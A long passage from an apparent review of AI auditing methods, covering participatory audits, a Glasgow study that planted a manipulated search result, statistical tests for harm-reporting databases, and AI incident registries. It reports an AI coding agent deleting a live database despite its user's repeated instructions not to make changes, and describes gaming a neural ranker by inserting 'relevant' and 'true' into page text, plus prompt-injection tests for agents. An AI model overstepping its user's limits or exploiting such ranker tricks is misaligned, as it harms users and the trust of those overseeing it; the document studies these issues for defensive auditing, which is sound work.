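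Extraction also concerns what happens to the data. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops with 22 public school educators in Hawai'i to design tools for auditing AI. The educators wanted to trace a source's genealogy, which is central to Hawaiian cultural practice, as well as see a citation. Zhao and colleagues warn that companies can train AI on Indigenous knowledge without giving anything back. Under the principle of data sovereignty, a community should own such data and control its use. Zhao and colleagues want communities to audit together and have a say in who takes part and what the audit is for.

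In *Making Algorithms Public*, Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024) question whether audits should aim to settle disputes at all. They use Bruno Latour's distinction between a "matter of fact", a specific question that evidence can settle, and a "matter of concern", where people still disagree about what to ask. For example, an auditor can test whether a coin is fair, but not whether a coin toss is a fair way to make a decision. Geiger and colleagues want audits to help the public keep questioning both a system and the institution that uses it.

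One of their cases is COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will face new charges. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly classified as high risk. The developer replied that the scores predicted rearrest equally well for each racial group. Both claims can be true when the groups have different rearrest rates. Suppose police rearrest 60 of 100 people in one group and 30 of 100 in another. The software labels 60 people in the first group and 24 in the second as high risk, and three-quarters of those labelled in each group are rearrested. It has then wrongly labelled 15 of the 40 people in the first group who were not rearrested, or 38%, but only 6 of the 70 in the second, or 9%.

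More data would not settle which of these rates should be equal, or whether courts should decide who stays in jail based on rearrest, which depends partly on where police patrol.

### The demand for evidence of scale

Regulators, courts and companies ask for numbers because they often have to decide whether a harm is common enough to require action. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses a four-fifths rule, under which a hiring test raises concern if one group passes at less than 80% of another group's rate. The business owners who sued Yelp lost because they lacked scientific evidence.

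Measured results can also prompt companies to act quickly. In 2018 the *Gender Shades* audit found that three commercial products for classifying faces as male or female were less accurate for darker-skinned women. Microsoft and IBM accepted the results and promised improvements, and a follow-up two years later found no significant gaps in the systems audited earlier.

Geiger and colleagues anticipate the objection that open-ended contestation is inefficient, and they welcome the slowness. That is a reasonable answer when the public is deciding whether to have a system at all, but it is less useful to someone who must prove discrimination before a judge. Their standard for success is also easy to meet. They credit all four of their cases with building at least some capacity for public accountability, although COMPAS remained in wide use and the maker of ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector, blocked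 a full audit.

Numbers can end a debate too early. Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with psychological games, worked with university researchers on an audit that found it met the four-fifths rule, and it later advertised itself as independently audited. The audit did not examine whether the games were a sensible way to choose employees, or how the company treated combinations of race and sex. Suppose 20% of white men and Black women pass, but only 10% of Black men and white women. If the four groups are the same size, men, women, Black applicants and white applicants all pass at 15%, so the company meets the rule for both sex and race even though some applicants have half the chance of others.

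Testing at scale does not require experts or companies to own the test. The Shipt shoppers helped choose the research questions and supplied the records, and still got a figure that others could check. Queer health groups could also run the moderation test, keep the original questions private and decide beforehand how large a gap matters. But if they could suppress unwelcome results, a regulator would have little reason to trust the favourable ones. The groups would need to register the plan, promise to publish whatever they found and let an outside statistician check the data on terms the groups had agreed to.

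## Search-engine workshops: what participants noticed and what they missed

Audits usually test problems that somebody has already noticed. Community reports cannot show how often people miss a problem, because nobody reports a fault they did not see. Researchers at the University of Glasgow therefore tampered with a search result and watched whether people noticed. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes their three workshops, held in November and December 2025 with 21 participants. The workshops were participatory audits, in which people who use a system judge it by their own standards. The participants listed a wide range of harms, but they largely accepted the altered result until facilitators pressed them to look again.

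### Two rankers and four tasks

The researchers built their own search engine for a stored copy of English-language Wikipedia, and participants used it on phones or tablets. It had two rankers, programs that order the results. BM25 scores a page by the query words it contains, giving more weight to rare words. MonoT5 is a neural network that estimates whether a page's text answers the query. It re-sorts BM25's top 100 results, so it can't show pages outside those 100.

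To confirm that the rankers behaved differently, the first author judged the relevance of the top 100 results for the two workshop queries and calculated two standard scores. In normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a relevant page in position *i* earns a credit of 1/log₂(*i* + 1), which is 1 for first place and 0.29 for tenth. The score is the sum of these credits divided by the sum for a perfect ordering. Mean average precision (MAP) is also higher when relevant pages are near the top, and both scores have a maximum of 1.

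| Query | Ranker | NDCG | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "famous doctor" | BM25 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| "famous doctor" | MonoT5 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| "Tylenol" | BM25 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| "Tylenol" | MonoT5 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

If NDCG covered the top ten results, 0.09 would mean roughly one relevant page, in fourth or fifth place.

Each workshop lasted two and a half hours. Participants first checked TikTok against a European transparency rule, looked at a Wikipedia search for "chemist", and wrote down what mattered to them in search results. They then did four tasks:

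1. They searched for "famous doctor" with BM25 and reviewed the top ten results.
2. They repeated the search with MonoT5.
3. They repeated it with extra controls. They could switch rankers, filter pages by details such as country, and turn on an "auto-fairness" function that evened out representation.
4. They searched for "Tylenol" with MonoT5 and saw only the top five results, one of which the researchers had altered.

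### The harms that participants described

MonoT5 had a perfect NDCG score for the query "famous doctor," but one participant in the second workshop wrote, "All dead? All men?" The score measured only whether each page was about a famous doctor, so a list of European men could get a perfect score.

After the tasks, participants wrote down causes and effects of problems with search, then linked them in a shared table. Rezk and colleagues sorted the results into four kinds of impact:

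| Impact | Examples of participants' concerns |
|---|---|
| Epistemic (on what people know) | Misinformation, confirmation bias, misplaced trust, the effort of checking credibility |
| Representational | Missing minority views, results that are too alike |
| Infrastructural | Unknown sources, no way to report or correct a result, power in few hands |
| Downstream social | Political polarisation, stereotypes, unfair advantage for content written to please AI rankers |

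Participants also reasoned about the causes and effects of bias. They thought biased results would increase polarisation by reinforcing people's existing beliefs, and that a few companies in control of AI tools could leave out dissenting views. One suspected that a company's shift to the right would affect English-language results about Western politics more than results about local politics elsewhere. Researchers could test this by running matched political queries in several languages at intervals. Others traced faults to a particular stage of the search process. One compared filtering the finished list of results to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

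These accounts are hypotheses, because nobody in the workshops measured polarisation or compared search companies. The facilitators also supplied some of the ideas. Their instructions for the opening exercise suggested fairness, unbiased ranking, accuracy, transparency and relevance, and participants' "remarkably consistent" expectations closely followed that list. The "chemist" search had already drawn attention to missing women and ethnic minorities. An expert who counted the men and women in the results would have found the same imbalance. The Wikipedia collection came from a research competition on this kind of fairness.

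Some contributions drew more on participants' experience. One participant who had worked in education remembered teaching students to check who ran a website, using a hostile page about Nelson Mandela that turned out to belong to the Ku Klux Klan.

### The altered Tylenol page

The altered result was a biography of Helen Keaney, which normally ranked 17th for "Tylenol". The researchers added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and snippet, the short extract below the title, and it rose into the top five. MonoT5 scores a page using a prompt that contains the query and the page's text and ends with the word "Relevant". The score depends on the probability the model assigns to the answer "true" rather than "false", so adding "relevant" and "true" to the page's text can raise it.

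Participants initially accepted the list as genuine, despite instructions to read all five snippets carefully. Someone in the third workshop wrote that the results "seem quite relevant". They became suspicious only after facilitators had prompted them several times to look at individual results. Someone in the second workshop then noticed that Keaney's snippet named Tylenol twice in one list of brands.

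Rezk and colleagues do not report how many people noticed the page without help. They count 18 occurrences of the theme "undetected manipulation & misplaced trust" in the transcripts and notes, but one person could account for several, so the figure does not mean that 18 of the 21 participants missed the tampering. Participants marked up printed screenshots before the researchers revealed the tampering. If the researchers had collected these sheets before the first prompt, they could have counted how many people had marked Keaney's page.

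### Whether trust was the cause

Rezk and colleagues argue that MonoT5's success with "famous doctor" led participants to trust it, which made them less critical. Participants had treated BM25's poor results as mechanical limitations, but they found MonoT5's list coherent and mostly believed the model was working as intended.

The workshops could not isolate this cause, because everyone did the tasks in the same order and there was no comparison group. Participants may have been tired by the fourth task, and the earlier activities had taught them to look for bias rather than tampering. Keaney's page was also a plausible result, since it must already have mentioned Tylenol for BM25 to find it. Tylenol is an American brand of the painkiller sold in Britain as paracetamol, so some participants in Glasgow may not have known what to expect.

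Other research makes an effect of trust plausible. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment that varied an automated system's reliability. People caught more of its failures when it failed more often, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. Those with more favourable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct its mistakes. Since the experimenters did not assign these attitudes, other differences between the participants could explain the result.

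But people may trust a fluent system before they have evidence that it is accurate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each question, they followed the always-right adviser 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. The Glasgow participants might therefore have accepted the Tylenol list even if they had never seen MonoT5 do well.

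The two explanations suggest different remedies. If trust builds up with use, auditors should look for tampering before a system has impressed them. If people trust fluent systems from the start, they need a way to check answers against the truth. A researcher could separate the explanations by randomly giving half the participants only BM25 in the earlier tasks, then showing everyone the same altered Tylenol list without naming the ranker. If the BM25 group noticed the tampering more often, earlier experience would be the likely reason. Reliably detecting a rise from 20% to 40% would take about 80 people per group.

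### Counting what people miss

With ordinary reports, an auditor knows how many people complained about a fault but not how many were shown it and overlooked it. Five complaints could mean that five people were shown the fault or that 5,000 were. A researcher who plants a fault knows that every participant was shown it, and so can calculate the share who missed it.

Software engineers have used this idea since 1972, when Harlan Mills proposed planting errors in a program to estimate how many real ones it contained. Suppose testers find 20 of 100 planted errors and 8 real ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the testers have found a fifth of the real errors, so the program had about 40 and 32 are still undiscovered. But often one kind is easier to find. According to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), people tend to plant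 simple errors, which may be why the method has estimated easy errors well and difficult ones badly.

For an invented example with 21 people, suppose that 4 mark the altered page before anyone prompts them. The detection rate is 4/21, or 19%, and the miss rate is 81%. The uncertainty is large. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of people and *z* = 1.96, Wilson's formula for a 95% interval is

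(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

which gives a range from 8% to 40%. If nobody had noticed, the true rate could still be as high as about 13%.

This calculation treats the 21 people as independent, but in a workshop, one person can alert a whole table to a problem or convince it that nothing is wrong. If that influence reduced the information to what seven or eight independent people would provide, the range would widen to roughly 4% to 55%. Collecting everyone's notes before any discussion would largely avoid the problem.

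The researcher should also show some participants an unaltered list, because people who know they are in an audit may call good results suspicious.

### Detection rates in larger experiments

Larger studies have measured how often people notice planted bias in search results. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues put 30 real web pages about the 2015 British election into a mock search engine (*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, 2017). Some participants saw the pages that favoured one candidate first. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether anything about the results had bothered them. They did not mention bias, because a leading question can make people report bias they had not noticed. They counted people as aware of the bias if their answers used words such as "biased" or "slanted".

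Only 8.1% of participants met this standard. In another group, where a banner above the results announced the bias, only 21.5% did. Many of the others had presumably read the banner but either did not mind the bias or did not mention it. The method can therefore badly undercount the people who notice bias, and Epstein and colleagues describe its result as a lower bound.

The share of participants who notice bias also varies with the subject. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, found that 38.2% of participants noticed biased rankings about AI, 50.3% about fracking and 28.6% about the origins of sexual orientation. In *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, only 5.48% noticed when researchers spread similar bias across three platforms, including a search engine. A rate measured with one altered Tylenol page is therefore a poor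 guide to how often the same people would notice a missing page or a political slant.

A confirmed fault in a live system can sometimes serve the same purpose as a planted one. *Be Careful; Things Can Be Worse than They Appear* (Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues) audited the ratings of 803 hotels and studied 162 users who had discovered Booking.com's inflated scores on their own. Epstein and colleagues report that study's awareness rate as 8.1%, the same as in their own experiment. Such a count would leave out users who noticed but wrote nothing about it.

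### Who was in the room

Seventeen of the 21 Glasgow participants were under 35, and most were students or university staff. All had said they were interested in the subject. It is unclear which way this biased the findings, because interested people might look harder than the public would, but might also like AI more and so question it less.

Replacing the participants with specialists might not have helped much. In one experiment, 20 of 24 experienced radiologists failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted into a lung scan, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies of people who were concentrating on a task and found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed something unexpected in plain view. The difference could easily be due to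 chance. Experts also miss faults they are supposed to find. Reviewers for a medical journal caught an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors researchers had added to reports of clinical trials, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*.

Personal experience may matter more than expertise when a fault concerns a particular group. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments in which 769 people looked at training images for a system that recognises emotions. In some versions, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black. Most participants noticed no bias, but Black participants were more likely to notice it, especially when the sad faces were mostly Black. A workshop with few members of the affected group could therefore miss such a fault.

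The Glasgow sample is large enough to show that people in an explicit audit can overlook tampering in a convincing list. Rezk and colleagues did not publish a count, and even with one, the sample would be too small and unusual to show how often this happens elsewhere.

### What silence from a community is worth

When a community reports no problem, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely its members were to notice a fault and mention it. Researchers looking for cases that contradict their theory may be tempted to count such a community as one without considering this.

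Suppose 21 people encounter a fault and each has a 19% chance of noticing it. If they notice independently and always report what they notice, the chance of getting no reports is 0.81^21, or about 1%, so getting none would be strong evidence that the fault was absent. But many people who notice a problem never report it. If only one in ten does, each person has a 1.9% chance of reporting the fault, and the chance of getting no reports rises to 0.981^21, or about 67%. An auditor who initially gave the fault a 50% chance of being present should still give it a 40% chance after getting no reports.

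An absence of reports from a larger community is more informative only if some members could see a fault. When a search engine leaves out an important page, every user still gets a plausible list, so a thousand users reporting nothing may be no more reassuring than 21. Faults are more likely to go unnoticed in fluent systems, because their mistakes look like competent answers.

Auditors can measure part of this weakness by planting several kinds of faults in a workshop and reporting how many the participants found. If participants found only two of ten altered pages, their failure to mention any real tampering would mean little. Participants may also need to see more than the search results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and other teams tried to discover it. Several succeeded,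 but the team without access to the training data failed. The Glasgow participants had asked for similar information, including which collection the articles came from and how the ranker ordered them.

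## Reporting databases: when complaints become statistical evidence

An auditor has to estimate how likely a community's members are to report harm before interpreting either their complaints or their silence. A group may complain more than others because a system harms it more, or because its members report harm more readily.

Public health agencies already use this kind of data. In the United States, patients, doctors and manufacturers report suspected side effects to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), and officials look for side effects that are reported unusually often. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) proposes similar databases for systems such as lending software. As reports come in, its method tests whether any group suffers more than its share of harm.

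### Share of reports and share of population

The database collects reports about one system. For each group, the method compares μ, the proportion of reports that come from its members, with μ₀, its share of everyone the system affects, such as all of a bank's loan applicants. A group with 10% of the applicants and 17.5% of the reports is over-represented in the reports by a factor of 1.75.

The database administrator chooses a factor β and tests the null hypothesis that μ ≤ β × μ₀.

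To get from over-representation to harm, Dai and colleagues use the report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, which is the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed. One report for every five people harmed gives a ratio of 0.2, whether or not the person reporting was really harmed. Write ρ(G) for the ratio within a group G. The argument has three steps:

1. By Bayes' rule, μ/μ₀ = Pr(report | G) / Pr(report).
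2. The chance of a report equals ρ times the chance of harm, both in the group and in the population. Therefore μ/μ₀ = [ρ(G)/ρ] × [Pr(harm | G) / Pr(harm)].
3. The last bracket is the group's relative risk, meaning its rate of harm divided by the average rate. If μ/μ₀ is at least β, and ρ(G) is at most *b* times ρ, the relative risk is at least β/*b*.

The number *b* is therefore a limit on reporting bias. In Dai and colleagues' example, β is 1.75 and *b* is 1.25, so the group's relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4.

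Suppose that a bank wrongly refuses 5,000 of its 100,000 applicants and that the database receives 1,000 reports, which makes ρ 0.2. A group of 10,000 applicants sends 175 of them. The number of people harmed in that group depends on how readily its members report:

| Reports per person harmed in the group | *b* | People harmed in the group | Rate of harm | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 700 | 7% | 1.4 |
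| 0.35 | 1.75 | 500 | 5% | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 350 | 3.5% | 0.7 |

The database looks the same in every row. If members of the group report 1.75 times as readily as the average applicant, they suffer no extra harm, and if they report 2.5 times as readily, the bank treats them better than average. Collecting more reports would make the estimate of 1.75 more precise but give no information about *b*.

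Reporting bias can also hide harm. If a group suffers harm at twice the average rate but is only 0.4 times as likely to report it, its share of reports is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times its share of the population, and the test will never flag it. People whom lenders have often refused may underreport harm in this way, since most of the Apple Card complainants were used to getting credit. A flag is evidence of harm if *b* is small, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence of fair treatment.

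### Checking after every report

Administrators will want to check reports often as they arrive, but an ordinary significance test is valid for only one check, at a sample size fixed in advance. Repeating a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm at ten evenly spaced points raises the overall risk to about 19%, and an administrator who never stops checking will eventually get a false alarm. A sequential test uses a stricter threshold to keep the risk of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level α, however often the administrator checks.

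Dai and colleagues adapt two sequential tests. The sequential Z-test counts the reports from a group and flags the group when the count after *t* reports reaches

*t* × βμ₀ + ½ √(2.07 × *t* × ln(*k*(2 + log₂ *t*)²/α)),

where *k* is the number of groups. The first term is the largest count that the null hypothesis predicts on average, and the second is a margin for chance. Take a group with 10% of the population, β = 1.75 and α = 10%. After 1,000 reports the first term is 175. A single planned check would flag the group at 191 reports, while the sequential test needs 237.

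The other test works like a bet against the null hypothesis. The administrator starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each report from the group multiplies the stake by 1 + λ(1 − βμ₀), and every other report multiplies it by 1 − λβμ₀, where λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 0.5, these factors are about 1.41 and 0.91 in the example. If 17.5% of reports come from the group, the stake neither grows nor shrinks on average. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by a theorem of Jean Ville. With α = 10%, the test therefore rejects the null hypothesis once the stake reaches 10. The method adjusts λ as reports come in.

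Testing many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an administrator tested 115 groups at the 10% level, and every group sat exactly at the limit that β allows, the administrator could expect up to 11 or 12 false flags. Dai and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of groups. Each group is then tested at 0.1/115, or about 0.09%, and the risk of any false flag stays at or below 10% even when groups overlap, as women and women over 65 do. With 115 groups, the correction raises the threshold in the example only from 237 reports to 254, because the number of groups enters the formula through a logarithm.

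How quickly the tests flag a group depends more on its size than on the number of groups. When two groups are over-represented by the same factor, the tests tend to flag the larger one first, so a small minority may wait longest for a result.

### Vaccines and young men

In early 2021 doctors described cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Dai and colleagues asked how soon their tests would have singled out young men. For 29 groups defined by age, sex or both, they compared each group's share of the VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination with its share of vaccinated people.

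With β = 2 and α = 10%, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, and males aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. A faster version of the Z-test, whose guarantee is only approximate, flagged the young men on 22 February, after 34 reports. Raising β to 3 delayed the betting test's first flag only to 5 April. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the highest risk.

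For β, Dai and colleagues relied on a second bound, on the rate of harm itself. Let *T* be how often harmed members of a group report and *F* how often unharmed members do, both as multiples of the population's average reporting rate. If *T* is greater than *F*, the group's rate of harm is at least (β − *F*)/(*T* − *F*). They assumed that *F* was at most 2 in every group, so a flag at β = 2 implies only that the rate was above zero. The bound is very sensitive to *T*. With β = 1.5 and *F* = 1, a *T* of 2 implies that the system harmed at least half the group, but a *T* of 50 implies only about 1%. Large values of *T* are plausible when harm is rare and few unharmed people report.

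The test also could not show that the vaccine caused the illness. Myocarditis is more common in young men anyway, so even a harmless vaccine could have produced an excess of reports from them. Vaccine monitors more often compare reports with the historical rate of an illness, which accounts for this but generally ignores that some groups report more than others. Dai and colleagues also knew in hindsight to look for myocarditis. An administrator in 2021 would have needed the doctors' case reports first, much as an auditor needs a complaint before choosing what to test.

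### Mortgages and simulated complaints

For the second trial, Dai and colleagues used public records of 2019 mortgage applications, in which the newsroom The Markup had found large racial disparities. They selected about 183,000 applicants to three large lenders and sorted them into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, meaning low debt payments relative to income.

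Nobody had collected complaints about these refusals, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. In the first, the probability that a refused applicant reported fell from 90% for those with the healthiest finances to 10% for the most indebted. In the second, every refused applicant reported. In the third, the most indebted were the most likely to report. Because the researchers had the full records, they could calculate each group's true relative risk and the true value of *b*, which a real administrator would not know.

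The table gives results for β = 1.6, averaged over 100 random orderings of the reports. "Guaranteed" is β divided by the true *b*.

| Who reports most | True *b* | Guaranteed relative risk | Betting test: reports before first flag | Betting test: true relative risk of flagged group | Approximate Z-test: reports before first flag | Approximate Z-test: true relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
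| Applicants with healthy finances | 1.4 | 1.14 | 4,157 | 1.82 | 886 | 1.68 |
| Everyone refused, equally | 2.3 | 0.70 | 2,714 | 1.75 | 586 | 1.69 |
| The most indebted applicants | 2.7 | 0.59 | 1,688 | 1.71 | 271 | 1.05 |

The betting test did much better than its guarantee. It flagged groups whose risk was about 70% above average, even when most reports came from people who had not suffered the harm. The approximate Z-test was faster but less reliable. When the most indebted applicants reported most often, the groups it flagged had an average risk only 5% above normal. This happened at only one of the four values of β the researchers tried, so small groups flagged by chance may partly explain it.

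Results this good depend on the data as well as the method. Groups with many unjustified refusals evidently had many other refusals too, so even misdirected complaints helped identify those groups. Another lender's records might not have this pattern. The results also depend heavily on β. When the healthiest applicants reported most, raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the betting test's average wait from 638 reports to 16,425. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which their tests allow without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

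Their definition of harm also has a weakness. They measured the share of everyone in a group who was both healthy and refused, rather than the share of healthy applicants who were refused. Suppose a lender refuses 10% of healthy applicants whatever their race, and 60% of one group are healthy, compared with 40% of another. The rates of harm are then 6% and 4%, so the first group appears to face 1.5 times the risk of the second, although the lender treats equally healthy applicants alike. As with the Apple Card, the result depends on which people the analyst compares.

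### What a reporting system for AI would need

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, extend the idea beyond unequal harm. Their proposed system covers one AI product and accepts reports from anyone the product affects, including, for a chatbot, its users' relatives. An administrator combines the reports over time and decides what pattern will trigger action, such as withdrawing a model or opening an investigation. In June 2026, the researchers knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

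Several existing systems have some of these features. The CFPB passes consumers' complaints to the companies concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from analysing those complaints together, although academics have found troubling patterns in them. The non-profit Mozilla used a browser extension, RegretsReporter, to collect videos that YouTube users regretted watching. Mozilla found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for these videos and that non-English speakers fared worst, but YouTube never disclosed whether it changed its algorithm in response. FairFare pools ride-hailing drivers' pay records, and its figures led to legislation.

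A company that runs the reporting database for its own product can fix faults quickly but can also ignore or conceal them. An outside group can put pressure on the company, but it usually cannot see how many people use the product, and it may run out of money. Outside projects can also disappear, as happened to UberCheats, an extension for checking Uber's pay.

Nobody can calculate μ₀ without usage figures. The vaccine and mortgage trials worked because governments publish vaccination rates and loan applications. No comparable public record shows who uses a chatbot, and the company may not know its users' race or age. A rule requiring companies to publish usage by country, language or age group would therefore help this method as much as a rule requiring them to accept complaints.

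The EU's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen otherwise, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026). California requires developers of the most advanced models to report catastrophic harms and certain security failures, and New York will do so from 2027. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) found no other jurisdiction with such a duty as of May 2026. Neither the European nor the American rules require the reports to be made public. Companies file these reports, so a customer's complaint counts only if the company treats it as an incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that there has been little work on helping members of the public report problems themselves.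 They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

### Counting incidents without a denominator

Public databases of AI incidents, which mostly collect news stories, are growing quickly. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a rising count can mean that AI has become more harmful, that more people use it, or that journalists report on it more. They tried to separate the first two for conversations in which Americans tell a chatbot about thoughts of suicide or self-harm. They counted a reply as harmful if it encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

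Mengesha and colleagues estimated that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But all conversations of this kind rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from about 60% to 33%. By these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation while harming more people, and the total alone would misleadingly suggest that each conversation had become riskier. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and OpenAI measured failures on deliberately challenging conversations. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave a 59% probability to growing use with falling risk and a 10% probability to growing risk. In the remaining 32% of simulations, the trend was too weak to classify.

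Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension, described in *MonitrLLM*, that collects more detail about ordinary failures. ChatGPT users submit a conversation with its purpose, a note on how it went and a rating from 1 to 5. In a two-week pilot, 26 students submitted 206 reports, and the researchers could analyse 194 of them. The average rating was 4.19, but the students' notes and ratings showed that 45 conversations, or 23.1%, had not met their goals. Conversations with follow-up questions failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges.

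A transcript alone would not have shown some of these failures. One student asked 16 follow-up questions, gave a rating of 4, and noted that about a tenth of the answers were wrong.

The students chose which conversations to report, so 23.1% isn't the failure rate of ChatGPT or even of these students' conversations. The true rate in their conversations would be about 9% if they were three times as likely to report a failure as a success, and about 38% if they were half as likely. Ojewale and colleagues propose adding an option that collects a random sample of conversations. The difference between the failure rates in the reports and the random sample would measure the reporting bias directly, and a large enough study could measure it separately for each group to estimate *b*. Researchers could also estimate *b* by planting faults and comparing how often different groups reported them.

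*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records from 2022 to September 2026 about AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and databases. It focuses on the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action itself. In 81 of these (24%), somebody suffered a real consequence.

The share of records that involve real harm depends almost entirely on where the records came from. Security researchers' warnings and demonstrations make up 242 of the 336 records, and only three of them involved real harm. The other 94 records describe attacks in the wild or failures with no attacker, and 78 of those involved real harm. If researchers published twice as many warnings next year, the share of harmful records would fall even if agents became no safer. Removing the ten most common sources raises the share from 24% to 40%.

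Kumar and colleagues therefore argue that selected disclosures can inform tests but do not give deployment rates. They demonstrate this with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. In every test, an attacker hides an instruction in material that the agent reads. But the full registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, including a report that a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it not to make changes. An agent could pass all of InjecAgent's tests and still fail in this way. One documented case is enough to show that a test is missing, so the finding needs no denominator. Their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how the registry is compiled. In addition, the second person who checked the labels could see the first person's decisions.

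### From a flag to an experiment

Counting reports and running a controlled test require different things:

| | Counting reports | Controlled test |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Each group's share of reports and of the people affected | Access to the system, or to a copy of it |
| Main assumption | No group reports more than *b* times as readily as average | The paired inputs differ only in the feature under test and resemble real use |
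| Result | A minimum for how much more harm a group suffers, from all causes | The effect of one feature on the output |
| Typical failure | Reporting habits look like harm, or conceal it | The test leaves out the situation in which the harm occurs |

An auditor who can easily query a system should test it after a flag at a low β, since a false alarm wastes only an afternoon. Suspending a product or suing its maker calls for stronger evidence, so the administrator should first ask what value of *b* could account for the reports without any real problem in the system. A group over-represented by a factor of 1.3 may just be better organised, especially if a union or online forum has urged its members to report. Explaining a factor of 6 this way would require the group's members to report six times as readily as average, which an auditor could check with a survey.

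When no one can experiment on the system, a random sample of cases can replace a controlled test. In the earlier example of the bank, confirming that it wrongly refused 7% of the group, against about 4.8% of everyone else, would take random samples of roughly 1,800 applicants from each population.

The flag may still be right if the experiment finds no effect. Suppose a bank reruns 5,000 stored applications with only the applicant's sex changed, and no decision changes. A rule that doesn't mention sex, such as one about credit history, could still put women at a disadvantage, so the next test should alter that rule. If several such tests find nothing, differences in reporting become the more likely explanation for the flag.

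Dai and colleagues suggest that groups can be batches of a medicine as well as demographic groups. For software, they could be versions or servers. When Anthropic's routing error began in 2025, it affected 0.8% of requests to one Claude model. If those requests failed twice as often as others, and users complained about the same proportion of failures everywhere, the misrouted requests would have produced about 1.6% of complaints. With β set at 1.2 and the server recorded for every complaint, the approximate Z-test would have flagged them after just under 4,000 complaints, and engineers would have known which servers to compare.
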